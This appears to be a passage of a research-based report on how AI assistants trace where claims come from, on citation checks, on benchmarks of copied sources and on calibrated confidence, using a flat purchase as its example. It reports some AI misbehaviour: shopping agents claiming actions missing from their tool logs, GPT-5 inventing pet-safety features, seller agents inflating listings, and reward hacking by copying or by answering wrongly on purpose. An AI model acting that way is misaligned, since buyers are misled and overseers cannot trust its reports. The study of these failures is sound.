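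An instruction to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent. But the models chose between fixed options and might behave differently when writing freely. The preference for official sources can also do harm when an official page only repeats what a seller typed.

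Paraphrases have a similar effect. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to contentious yes-or-no questions. The documents were either distinct or rewordings of a single document. Rewordings changed the answer more often in all four models. DeepSeek-R1-8B, for example, switched in 76.5 per cent of cases with rewordings and 67.6 per cent with distinct documents. In Llama-3.1-70B, the model Naphade examined most closely, distinct documents changed the answer more often when there were only one or two, but rewordings overtook them as the number grew.

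The effect weakened when the model had already seen one document on each side, so an assistant has reason to search for evidence against the seller's claim as well as for it. Asking the model which source it relied on is less useful. When Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, the model was right on only 26 per cent of questions.

### LaunderBench: counting copies as confirmation

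Unlike those two experiments, LaunderBench, published in November 2026, shows models which page copied from which. One scenario from its pilot set concerns the melting point of Karneth bronze, an alloy that doesn't exist. Four pages, with names that suggest an encyclopedia or a trade news site, state 924 °C as fact, and each cites only a fifth page. That page is a blog post by someone who melts scrap in a garage, never got a clean thermometer reading and based the figure on a hunch. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, answered that the figure was well established and "widely documented across multiple sources".

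Jiao and colleagues call this citation laundering. The full benchmark has 100 such weak-origin scenarios, each with five pages, in 20 subject areas. In some, every page cites the origin directly. In others, the citations run from one page to the next, or form two chains that look separate but end at the same origin. Anthropic's Claude Opus drafted the scenarios, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked that it had no prior knowledge of the claims, so that memory would not supply the answer. The checks rejected roughly 40 per cent of first drafts.

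Ninety-six of the scenarios have a matched control, in which at least two independent primary records support the same claim. The controls catch over-hedging, because a model that doubted everything would pass the scenarios but fail every control. A judge model classified each answer by whether it presented the claim as established. Two stronger judges agreed with it on about 98 per cent of a large sample of these decisions.

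The paired discrimination score combines the two halves of the test and is averaged over the 96 matched pairs. A pair scores 1 if the model calls only the control established, -1 if it calls only the weak-origin version established, and 0 if it calls both or neither established. A model that accepts everything or nothing therefore scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1.

The last two columns of the table come from a separate test, explained below.

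| Model | Weak-origin claims called established (of 100) | Controls accepted | Discrimination | Neutral pages, one origin: established | Neutral pages, two origins: established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100% | 0.03 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100% | 0.24 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100% | 0.27 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 100% | 0.28 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 100% | 0.38 | 89 | 100 |
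| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 97% | 0.43 | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100% | 0.71 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 100% | 0.95 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100% | 0.98 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96% | 0.96 | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79% | 0.79 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92% | 0.92 | 0 | 50 |

Laundering rates ranged from 0 to 96 per cent, with a wide gap between the seven models that laundered often and the five that rarely did. Among the six models with the highest rates, 79 per cent of the laundered answers explicitly appealed to agreement between several sources. Yet when one page carried an editor's note that the figure was unverified and came from a single unsupported source, no model called more than 4 of the 100 claims established. The models could act on a warning someone else had written, but many had trouble reaching the same conclusion from the citations. Claude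 Sonnet accepted fewer of the controls, partly because it sometimes objected to the pages' placeholder web addresses. With a plainer instruction, it accepted 94 of 96.

The exact rates depend on which model wrote the scenarios. On smaller sets written by two other models, the average rate for the seven models that laundered claims fell from 65 per cent to 26 and 32 per cent, and the other five models tested laundered none.

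For the separate test, Jiao and colleagues built 100 pairs of page sets, with every page written in the same neutral style, like a registry entry. The sets in each pair differ only in two citations, which determine whether the pages rest on one origin or on two independent ones. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 of the 100 sets with one origin and 93 of the 100 with two. o3 and Claude Opus also shifted strongly, while the other models on the panel shifted far less. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer Google model tested separately, went from 18 to 99.

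Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet had almost perfect records on the weak-origin scenarios but, surprisingly, accepted 68 and 53 of the neutral claims that had a single origin. They had been cautious earlier because the origin was worded as a guess or a hunch, not because of the links. In a further version, where the origin pages were also worded as guesses, no model called more than 4 of 100 claims established, regardless of how the pages were linked.

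This is the more worrying result for property, because a guess in a listing isn't marked as one. "Rewired in 2019" is worded as confidently as a registry entry, so a model that relies on tone to spot weak sources would probably accept it.

### Handing the record to the model that answers

Some models could identify where a claim came from but failed to use that information. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named the single origin in 84 of the 100 neutral one-origin sets, but called the claim established in 98 of them. Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini progressively more help with 30 weak-origin scenarios. It still laundered 22 when given the complete map of citations, 6 when given a list of the origins, and none when given the conclusion itself, as a source type or a licence.

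The researchers then split reading and answering into separate steps, using GPT-4o for both. In the first step, it read the pages and wrote a short briefing. In the second, it answered from the briefing alone. When asked to fill in a source type for each claim, GPT-4o recognised 97 of the 100 weak cases. When it answered from its prose briefing, 76 of the 100 answers called the claim established. When the source type it had assigned was attached to the briefing, the number fell to 3.

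Labels help only to the extent that they are correct. GPT-4o-mini recognised only 23 of the weak cases, and attaching its labels reduced its laundered answers only from 96 to 73. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus write the briefing and a typed record (one with fixed fields). Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini) wrote the answers. None of their 400 answers to weak-origin scenarios called the claim established, while all 384 answers to controls did. Using GPT-5-mini, a much cheaper labeller, also resulted in no laundered answers out of 400.

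The answering models followed wrong labels as closely as correct ones. GPT-4.1-mini, when used as the labeller, wrongly marked 41 weak-origin scenarios as having independent sources. The answering models called the claim established in 159 of the 164 resulting cases, and in none of the 236 cases where the label was right. If a record wrongly lists the seller's figure for floor area as measured by an independent assessor, the assistant will very likely tell the buyer that an assessor measured it.

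A model that labels everything as weak doesn't solve the problem. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, correctly marked all 100 weak-origin scenarios but recognised only 1 of the 96 controls. Anyone choosing a model for this job therefore needs to test it on both good and bad evidence.

A fixed English sentence worked exactly as well as the structured version with the same content, so the file format did not matter. It did matter that no model rewrote the conclusion along the way. When Claude Opus was instead told to write a free-form briefing explaining how the claim was grounded, the answering models still laundered nothing, but they accepted only 344 of the 384 controls. The briefings sometimes added caveats, and the answers became too cautious.

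The experiments also showed that the labels had no option for a single reliable source that other pages repeat, so Jiao and colleagues added the number of independent sources to the record they released. For the flat, if four portals copy the floor area from the energy certificate, the figure has only one independent source, but a good one. The record needs both the count and the source label, because neither can be worked out from the other.

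With more handovers there are more chances to lose the record. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures this with a provenance preservation rate, the share of claims at each stage whose record arrives complete. An output passes only if it meets five conditions:

1. It is in the required format and contains the claim.
2. Its support status matches the one the program received.
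3. It names the same source.
4. It keeps the evidence.
5. Its history and count of handovers match the current stage.

The rate covers one stage at a time, so a high rate at each stage can still mean a larger loss overall. If each of four programs kept 95 per cent of records intact, and their failures were unrelated, only about 81 per cent would survive all four. A wrong label would also count as intact at every stage if each program copied it exactly.

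### How far the results carry over

The LaunderBench data are from June and July 2026, and the twelve models tested include none of the newest. The trend in the table suggests that stronger models would do better, but Claude Sonnet's results show that a model can get a clean score on one test and still have a weakness that shows up on another.

The claims are also invented, so models can't answer from memory, but the experiment lacks the reputations and half-familiar facts of real searches. As a rough check, Jiao and colleagues collected 20 documented cases of circular reporting from the real web, including the story that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster. Given only pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 as established and Claude Opus presented 1. Opus sometimes recalled that a story was false, so the comparison reflects memory as well as how the models read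 sources.

Each handover carried a single claim. A description of a flat might contain 20 claims, each with a different licence, and the answering model would have to keep them apart while writing readable paragraphs. Nobody has shown that the scores would stay perfect under these conditions. Checking whether each cited page supports its sentence would not show this either, because five copied pages can all support the same false statement.

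The most serious difference is that every LaunderBench page shows which pages it cites, which property portals rarely do. In a small pilot, the researchers left out the weak origin and gave the models only the confident pages that repeated it, which is what a search for a flat may well return. GPT-4o-mini then laundered 23 of 30 claims, and even Claude Haiku laundered 5. An assistant there has to work out which pages copied which from publication dates, similar wording and shared mistakes. The number it enters under "independent origins" is then an inference, and the record should mark it as one.

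## Checking each statement against the source it cites

Even with an accurate provenance record, a model can write a sentence that goes further than the record allows. Developers can catch many of these errors by comparing the finished answer with its sources:

1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Find the passage that each claim cites.
3. Judge whether the passage supports the claim fully, partly or not at all.
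4. Count the results. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the sentence they follow.

People can do the judging, but in large tests and in training a language model usually does it.

### Six sentences about the flat

Suppose an assistant writes six sentences about the flat and can cite the seller's listing and the 2021 energy certificate.

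| Sentence | Cites | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The flat has a floor area of 62 square metres. | Listing | Full |
| 2. All the wiring dates from 2019. | Listing | Partial: "rewired in 2019" leaves open how much |
| 3. The street is quiet. | Listing | Full |
| 4. An assessor inspected the flat in 2021. | Certificate, listing | Full, from the certificate alone |
| 5. The wiring is safe. | Certificate | None: it has no entry for wiring |
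| 6. The lift was out of order last week. | Nothing | None |

Three of the six sentences have full support, so citation recall is 50 per cent, or 58 per cent if partial support counts as half. Four of the six citations help support their sentences, so precision is 67 per cent. The other two, the listing for sentence 4 and the certificate for sentence 5, add no support.

The user reported the broken lift, so sentence 6 has a source that the assistant failed to name. Yet deleting the sentence is the easiest way to improve the score. This raises recall to 60 per cent, but the buyer loses the warning about the lift. A checker needs a separate list of facts that a good answer should contain to notice the loss.

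### From "according to" to automatic scores

The third step is based on *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), which defined the standard "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A statement meets this standard if an ordinary reader would agree with it if "according to" and the source's name were added. The reader interprets the statement in context, so in "It has two bedrooms" they take "it" to mean the flat. The definition assumes that this reader is an idealised speaker of the language, which real raters can only approximate.

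ALCE, a benchmark from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), automated the judging with a model that predicts whether one text follows from another. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) explains that ALCE computes recall by testing each sentence against all its cited passages together. For precision, it removes one citation and checks whether the remaining ones still support the sentence. ALCE also measures how many of the expected facts an answer contains, so an assistant would score lower for leaving out the lift.

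ALCE's automatic judgements matched human ones 85.1 per cent of the time for recall and 77.6 per cent for precision. Its model could not detect partial support, so it would probably flag the citation in sentence 2 as irrelevant. Human raters accepted about a third of the citations it flagged this way.

More recent tests show that a working link to a page on the right topic is weak evidence that the page supports the statement. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the strongest models, more than 94 per cent of links worked and more than 80 per cent of the linked content was relevant, but factual accuracy was only 39 to 77 per cent. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other benchmarks. On one, citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent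 for Claude with search. On the other, the best system reached only 65 per cent for citation quality. The benchmarks use different questions and scoring rules, so these numbers don't rank the systems.

The judges make mistakes too. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight language models with reference labels, using F1, a score that falls when a judge misses supported claims or accepts unsupported ones. On factual support, the models scored between 0.649 and 0.750, too close for the test to separate them. GPT-5-mini scored 0.908 on whether a source was relevant but only 0.710 on whether it supported the claim. The test was deliberately hard, since only 18.4 per cent of its citations gave real support. Still, a gap of a few points between two assistants' citation scores may reflect only the judge's errors.

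*CAGE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that models confuse relevance with support partly because they choose claims and citations at the same time. With five documents and six claims, each citing at least one document, there are nearly 900 million possible assignments. The CAGE system first maps which documents support which points, much as a set of provenance records would, and then writes the answer. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the citation score on one set of questions to 81, from 67 for the best earlier method. On a set written by experts, the score rose from 51 to 77.

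### DR Tulu's citation reward

A support score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Unlike a reward based on user approval, it doesn't depend on whether anybody liked the answer. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, used one to train an open research agent with 8 billion parameters. Their citation reward has these parts:

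- **Valid citations.** This is the share of cited identifiers that match a passage the agent actually retrieved. An answer with no citations gets 0.
- **Recall for each claim.** A judge model gives 1 if the cited passages together fully support the claim, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim without a citation gets 0 if it needs one and 1 if it doesn't.
- **Precision for each claim.** The judge gives 1 if the cited passages are relevant and 0 if they aren't. A claim without a citation gets 1.
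- **F1 for each claim.** With recall *r* and precision *p*, this is 2*rp*/(*r* + *p*), or 0 if both are 0.

The reward is 0.6 times the average F1 plus 0.4 times the share of valid citations. In the description of the flat, sentences 1, 3 and 4 score 1, sentence 2 scores 0.67, and sentences 5 and 6 score 0, for an average of 0.61. Both sources exist, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.61 + 0.4, or about 0.77. That is high for a description in which half the sentences lack full support. The useless citation in sentence 4 doesn't lower the score, because the judge reads the two sources together. An answer that cited real passages for claims they didn't support at all would still get a reward of 0.4.

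On a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision from 65.3 to 90.5 per cent and its recall from 51.6 to 71.6. The citation reward may account for only part of this gain, since the main run used it for just the first 650 training steps. When Shao and colleagues continued training to step 1,300 with and without the reward, the version without it averaged slightly higher on four benchmarks, at 61.2 against 60.6. They attribute most of the improvement to their rubrics, which are question-specific criteria that another model writes and revises during training. The comparison can't show what would have happened without the citation reward from the start.

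Some of those rubrics penalised agents for copying retrieved text word for word to raise their citation precision.

### Why a support reward pays for copying

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied this problem directly in October 2026. They looked at a common reward, the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model finds supported by the retrieved passages. A sentence copied from a passage almost always passes. If *c* is the share of copied sentences that pass, *a* the share of sentences in the model's own words that pass, and *k* the share of sentences that are copied, then:

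reward = *a* + *k*(*c* − *a*)

In one collection of model answers, human raters found that 12.2 per cent of the sentences the models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9 per cent of the sentences they copied. At those rates, a model could raise its share of supported sentences from 87.8 to 98.1 per cent by copying everything instead of writing its own sentences, without getting any better at describing evidence.

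Pham and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, then tried two standard remedies: a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour and a penalty for copying. All figures in the table are percentages except the word counts. An empty sentence is one that the checker would accept from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

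| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With penalty for moving away | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

When trained with the reward alone, the model gave answers of about 14 words, most of them copied. The penalty for copying stopped that, but the model then declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions. Every trained version earned a higher reward than the original model but found fewer of the expected answers.

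Their alternative, authored-sentence credit, gives credit only to sentences that pass three tests. Fewer than half of the sentence's words may fall in runs of five or more words that appear exactly in the passages. The checker must not accept the sentence when given the question without the passages. When given the passages, the checker must assign at least a 50 per cent probability that they support the sentence. Credit rises from 0 at 50 per cent to 0.58 at 75 per cent and 1 at 100 per cent.

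They also changed training to compare individual sentences instead of whole answers. The usual algorithm, GRPO, rewards or penalises every sentence in an answer equally, so a copied sentence is rewarded if the rest of the answer is good enough. Among the sentences whose likelihood it changed, GRPO made 72.0 per cent of the copied ones more likely, and 75.5 per cent of the supported ones in the model's own words, so it barely distinguished between the two. The new method compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight answers sampled for that question. A sentence that fails any test always ranks last.

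Across four models and five sets of questions, the error rate of sentences in the models' own words fell by a median of 38 per cent, as scored by a judge not used in training. The models also wrote 46 per cent more supported sentences of their own. Other methods cut the error rate by 31 to 36 per cent, but nearly always because the models copied more, wrote less or made their sentences less informative. Human raters confirmed the improvement for one model, finding 24.8 per cent of its sentences unsupported, down from 33.2 per cent.

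The copying test compares strings of words, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own wording. The method also made models refuse less often, including on questions that the passages did not answer. The method does allow short quotations, which is useful in the flat example. The sentence "The seller's listing describes the flat as 'rewired in 2019'" contains only three copied words in a row, so the test doesn't treat it as copied.

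### Catalogue rows and tool logs

The same check works when the source is one cell of a table, such as the floor area on an energy certificate. In *RSAT*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained six small models to cite the cells behind each step of their reasoning. After the models had imitated 900 worked examples, about 99 per cent of their citations pointed to cells that existed, but the average score for how well the cited cells supported the reasoning was only 0.22 out of 1. Reinforcement learning with a reward for support raised it to 0.83. The same checking model supplied both the reward and the final score, so the true gain may be smaller.

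The models did poorly when asked to add citations after answering. On average, only 12.7 per cent of those outputs were in a readable format, so the result mainly shows that small models struggle with the two-step task.

A shopping assistant also makes claims about its own actions. The source for these claims is the tool log, which records every search and every change to the cart. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (September 2026), Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde built a simulated shop with 10,000 products and ran eight open-weight agents through 160 trials each. A model extracted the claims from each agent's messages and sorted them by type. Ordinary code then checked claims about actions and numbers, and a judge model compared claims about product features with the product's catalogue row.

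| Type of claim | Evidence | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, such as having added an item to the cart | Tool log | 5.0% | 15.8% |
| Price, stock or total | Catalogue and reconstructed cart | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| Product feature | Catalogue row, read by a judge | 5.0% | 25.2% |

Qwen3-30B had the highest rates for both actions and features. It often announced actions that had no matching call in the log, although the numbers it stated were about as accurate as other agents'. GPT-OSS 20B also had a high rate for features, at 23.6 per cent, while the other six agents stayed between 5.0 and 6.3. An overall accuracy score would have hidden these differences. The feature rates are the least certain, because nobody compared the judge with human raters, and a second judge gave two of the agents lower average scores for unsupported claims.

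A property assistant also needs the action check. "I searched the public register and found no electrical certificate" reports something the assistant did, so it can be checked against the log. Without that check, a buyer would take an invented search as evidence of a real gap in the records.

In *Shopping Companion* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user with a toddler and a curious cat wanted a lizard repellent. GPT-5 opened a product record that listed only "With Lights, Portable, Eco-Friendly", then told the user that the device was ultrasonic and "100% safe for humans and pets", which could have done harm. It had inferred these features from the product's title. GPT-5 failed 69 tasks in a sample of 200. Unverified features were the most common type of error, accounting for 27 of those failures.

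Whether the repellent's safety claim passes the check depends on which text counts as the source. The product record doesn't support the claim, but a checker that accepted product titles would have passed it if the title contained the words "pet safe". The seller normally writes both the title and the record, so a "pet safe" entry in the record would have been easier to cite but not much better evidence that the repellent is safe for the cat.

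An assistant can also give sound reasons and still recommend the wrong thing. *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 145 difficult shopping problems. For each requirement and each recommended product, a judge decided whether the model's explanation was factually correct and logical. GPT-5.2's explanations passed 91.7 per cent of the time, and human experts' passed 91.0 per cent. But when the recommended products were compared with a list that people had verified, GPT-5.2 scored an F1 of only 17.8 per cent, against 30.0 for the experts. The judge agreed with people on 94.5 per cent of individual decisions about the reports, so its errors probably don't explain the gap between GPT-5.2's two scores. Checking each sentence separately doesn't show that the assistant considered the right products or enforced every requirement.

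### When the seller is the source

Suppose the assistant shortens its description to three sentences: "The flat has a floor area of 62 square metres. Somebody rewired it in 2019. The street is quiet." Each sentence cites the listing, which fully supports it. Citation recall and precision are both 100 per cent, and DR Tulu's citation reward is 1, the maximum. The scores would be the same if the listing were wrong, for example if the flat measured 57 square metres, the electrician had replaced only one fuse box and lorries used the street all night.

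Rewording doesn't help, because the assistant would also get authored-sentence credit for "There is little traffic noise" if the listing supported it. Citing portals that copied the listing doesn't help either.

The AIS test can't detect when an assistant leaves out an attribution, because the rater supplies it when judging the statement. If the assistant tells a buyer "The street is quiet", the rater decides whether "According to the listing, the street is quiet" is correct. The listing does say this, so the statement passes, even though the buyer reads it without the attribution.

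A checker for claims about physical things should therefore also look up each claim's source label in the provenance record and test whether the sentence itself contains the attribution or hedge that the label requires. Of the six sentences in the first description, only the one about the assessor's inspection would pass.

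## Estimating how likely a seller's claim or an inference is to be true

A citation check can confirm that the listing contains the words "rewired in 2019", but the buyer also wants to know how likely the claim is to be true. Bayes' rule calculates that probability from how common rewiring is in similar flats and how often sellers of rewired and unrewired flats make the claim.

### What a seller's word is worth

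In an invented example, 40 of 100 similar flats have new wiring, and 32 of those 40 sellers (80 per cent) mention it in the listing. The claim's value as evidence depends on how many of the other 60 sellers also make it.

| Other sellers who also claim it | True claims | False claims | Chance that a claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 6 | 84% |
| 40% | 32 | 24 | 57% |
| 80% | 32 | 48 | 40% |

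In the bottom row, sellers make the claim equally often whether or not it is true, so a buyer who reads it learns nothing about whether it is true. The false claims may be honest mistakes.

The calculation is easier to extend in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Before anyone reads the listing, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. If 40 per cent of the other sellers make the claim, the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 40 = 2, which raises the odds to 1.33, a probability of 57 per cent.

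Suppose the assistant then finds the electrician's own record of the job, which is ten times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 13.3, or a probability of 93 per cent. If the assistant instead finds a portal's copy of the listing, the probability stays at 57 per cent, because the copy adds no evidence and so has a ratio of 1. An assistant that mistook four such copies for four more independent claims would double the odds four times and arrive at 96 per cent.

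The estimate also depends on the starting figure. In a newer block where electricians have rewired only 10 per cent of flats, the same words from the same kind of seller would raise the probability that a flat has been rewired to 18 per cent.

If a claim is doubtful, so is any inference drawn from it. If 70 per cent of genuine rewiring jobs cover the whole flat, the chance that this flat was fully rewired is 0.57 × 0.70, or about 40 per cent. An assistant that told the buyer to set nothing aside for electrical work would be relying on an inference that is more likely to be false than true.

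### How incentives change a seller's reliability

The rate of false claims is the hardest of these figures to estimate, because it depends on who writes the listings and what they gain. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) studied a market in which AI agents write the listings. The listings were for real programs that collect data from Amazon or Instagram, ten for each platform. The researchers ran every program on 30 products or accounts and recorded which of twelve fields, such as price or rating, it returned, so they knew which claims were true.

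Each program had a seller agent, which saw a sample of the program's output, all the current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each one. The seller's only instruction was to get chosen more often. Before each of 19 rounds, it could rewrite its description in at most 300 characters. Buyer agents then chose a program based only on the descriptions.

The table gives averages for the last five rounds of one set of Amazon markets, with Claude Code as the buyer. A claim held up if the program returned the field for at least half of the products.

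| Seller model | Fields claimed per description | Claims that did not hold up | Share that held up | Buyer success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 67% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.0 | 1.1 | 63% | 92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 59% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.8 | 1.2 | 57% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.1 | 5.8 | 28% | 26% |

All five models inflated their descriptions, four of them mildly. The Gemini sellers also copied one another's wording until buyers could no longer tell the programs apart and mostly took whichever came first in the list. The buyers' success rate fell to about the level of random choice. One program, a database of sellers' contact details, could answer none of the 360 test questions, but its agent began to advertise it as a product scraper, and buyers chose it up to 53 times in a round.

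Tang and colleagues then changed the instruction in shorter runs. Under the original wording, the Gemini sellers made 3.9 claims per description that their own sample output contradicted. A sentence asking them to describe only what the program returns cut this number to 0.8, while a statement that revenue depended entirely on being chosen raised it to 5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 throughout. Incentives therefore affected the Gemini sellers' reliability much more than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and a buyer who sees only the listing cannot tell which kind of model wrote it.

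In the worst case, shown in the bottom row of the rewiring table, sellers lose nothing by making a claim, buyers cannot check it and every seller wants to be chosen. Economists theorize that every seller will then make the claim, so it will carry no information. Tang and colleagues suggest that the platform publish its own records of what each program returns, next to the description. A property portal could do something similar by showing the certificate's floor area beside the seller's.

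People selling flats usually sell one at a time and expect the buyer to visit. This probably discourages false claims about the number of bedrooms more than false claims about cables inside the walls. An assistant therefore needs separate error rates for different kinds of claim and seller, and somebody has to keep those rates up to date.

### Scoring a stated probability

The usual way to score a stated probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. For a claim that is true 57 per cent of the time, the average scores are:

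- **Stating 95 per cent:** 0.57 × 0.05² + 0.43 × 0.95² = 0.39
- **Stating 57 per cent:** 0.57 × 0.43² + 0.43 × 0.57² = 0.245

In general, if the claim is true with probability *p* and the assistant states *q*, the average score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The assistant can reduce the first part only by learning more about the flat. The second part is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. A scoring rule is called proper if an honest probability gets the best average score.

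Researchers also report expected calibration error and AUROC. To calculate expected calibration error, they sort answers into groups by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, so an error of 0.20 means confidence is off by about 20 percentage points. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both matter because an assistant that gave every rewiring claim 57 per cent could be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in deciding which claims to check.

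### Training a model with the Brier score

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as an answer the model knows. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* explains that this is dangerous because a model that is "95 percent sure" but right only half the time gives users no reason to seek a second opinion.

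Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the reward and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, and then states its confidence *q*:

reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, so the reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². This is highest when the model states *q* = *p*. The average is then *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 57 per cent chance of being right, a model that states 57 per cent gets 0.32 on average, and one that states 95 per cent gets 0.18.

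Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Answering those questions resembles describing a flat when documents about it are missing.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other question sets | Calibration error on those sets |
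|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model far better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its own uncertainty helped much less, reducing its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. But RLCR's error of 0.21 on other questions is still large, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the model may assign high confidence to several contradictory answers.

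*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used an algebraically identical reward on factual questions. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent.

Giving one answer with one confidence level doesn't work well when "rewired" could mean the whole flat, one circuit or a fuse box. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to several answers, each with its own confidence. On a medical data set, the resulting model gave three possible diagnoses per patient, of which 0.77 were correct on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate answers from an ordinary RLCR model. But its first answer was right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the ordinary model. An assistant trained this way might cover the possible meanings of "rewired" better but be worse at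 choosing the most likely one.

### Where trained confidence goes wrong

RLCR can lower the average error without teaching a model to use the full range of confidence levels. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per maths question from each of three models. The models gave a confidence below 50 per cent for fewer than 5 per cent of the answers, and their confidence clustered on the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones. The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR. Its accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

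The cause is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model outputs, so a model that almost never states 30 per cent confidence gets almost no feedback on doing so. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage before RLCR. They had the model answer each question 50 times, then trained it on confidence targets halfway between its success rate on that question and the result of each answer. If it solved a question 20 times out of 50, the target was 70 per cent for a right answer and 20 per cent for a wrong one. They used equal numbers of examples for each target value. With the extra stage, calibration error after RLCR was 0.09 on maths and 0.18 on other subjects, compared with 0.14 and 0.31 without it.

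In this study, RLCR alone still raised AUROC on the maths tests from 0.72 to 0.82, so the model did learn something about which answers were wrong.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found the same clustering and attributed it to having the model write its confidence as a number. Their method reserves two special tokens (the units of text a model produces) and calculates confidence from the relative probability the model assigns to each. The resulting confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly, without the model first having to try a particular number. Dropping written numbers is not the only remedy, though, since Wang and colleagues reduced the clustering while keeping them.

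The weight on the Brier score also matters. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. If the Brier score counts double, an honest attempt receives an average reward of *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence receives 0, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up on hard questions. RLCR avoids this problem because its average reward for an honest attempt, *p*², is never negative.

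They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with each reward. The table shows each trained model's accuracy on questions with missing paragraphs, grouped by difficulty, and on the easiest group from a set of maths problems.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | Maths, easiest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
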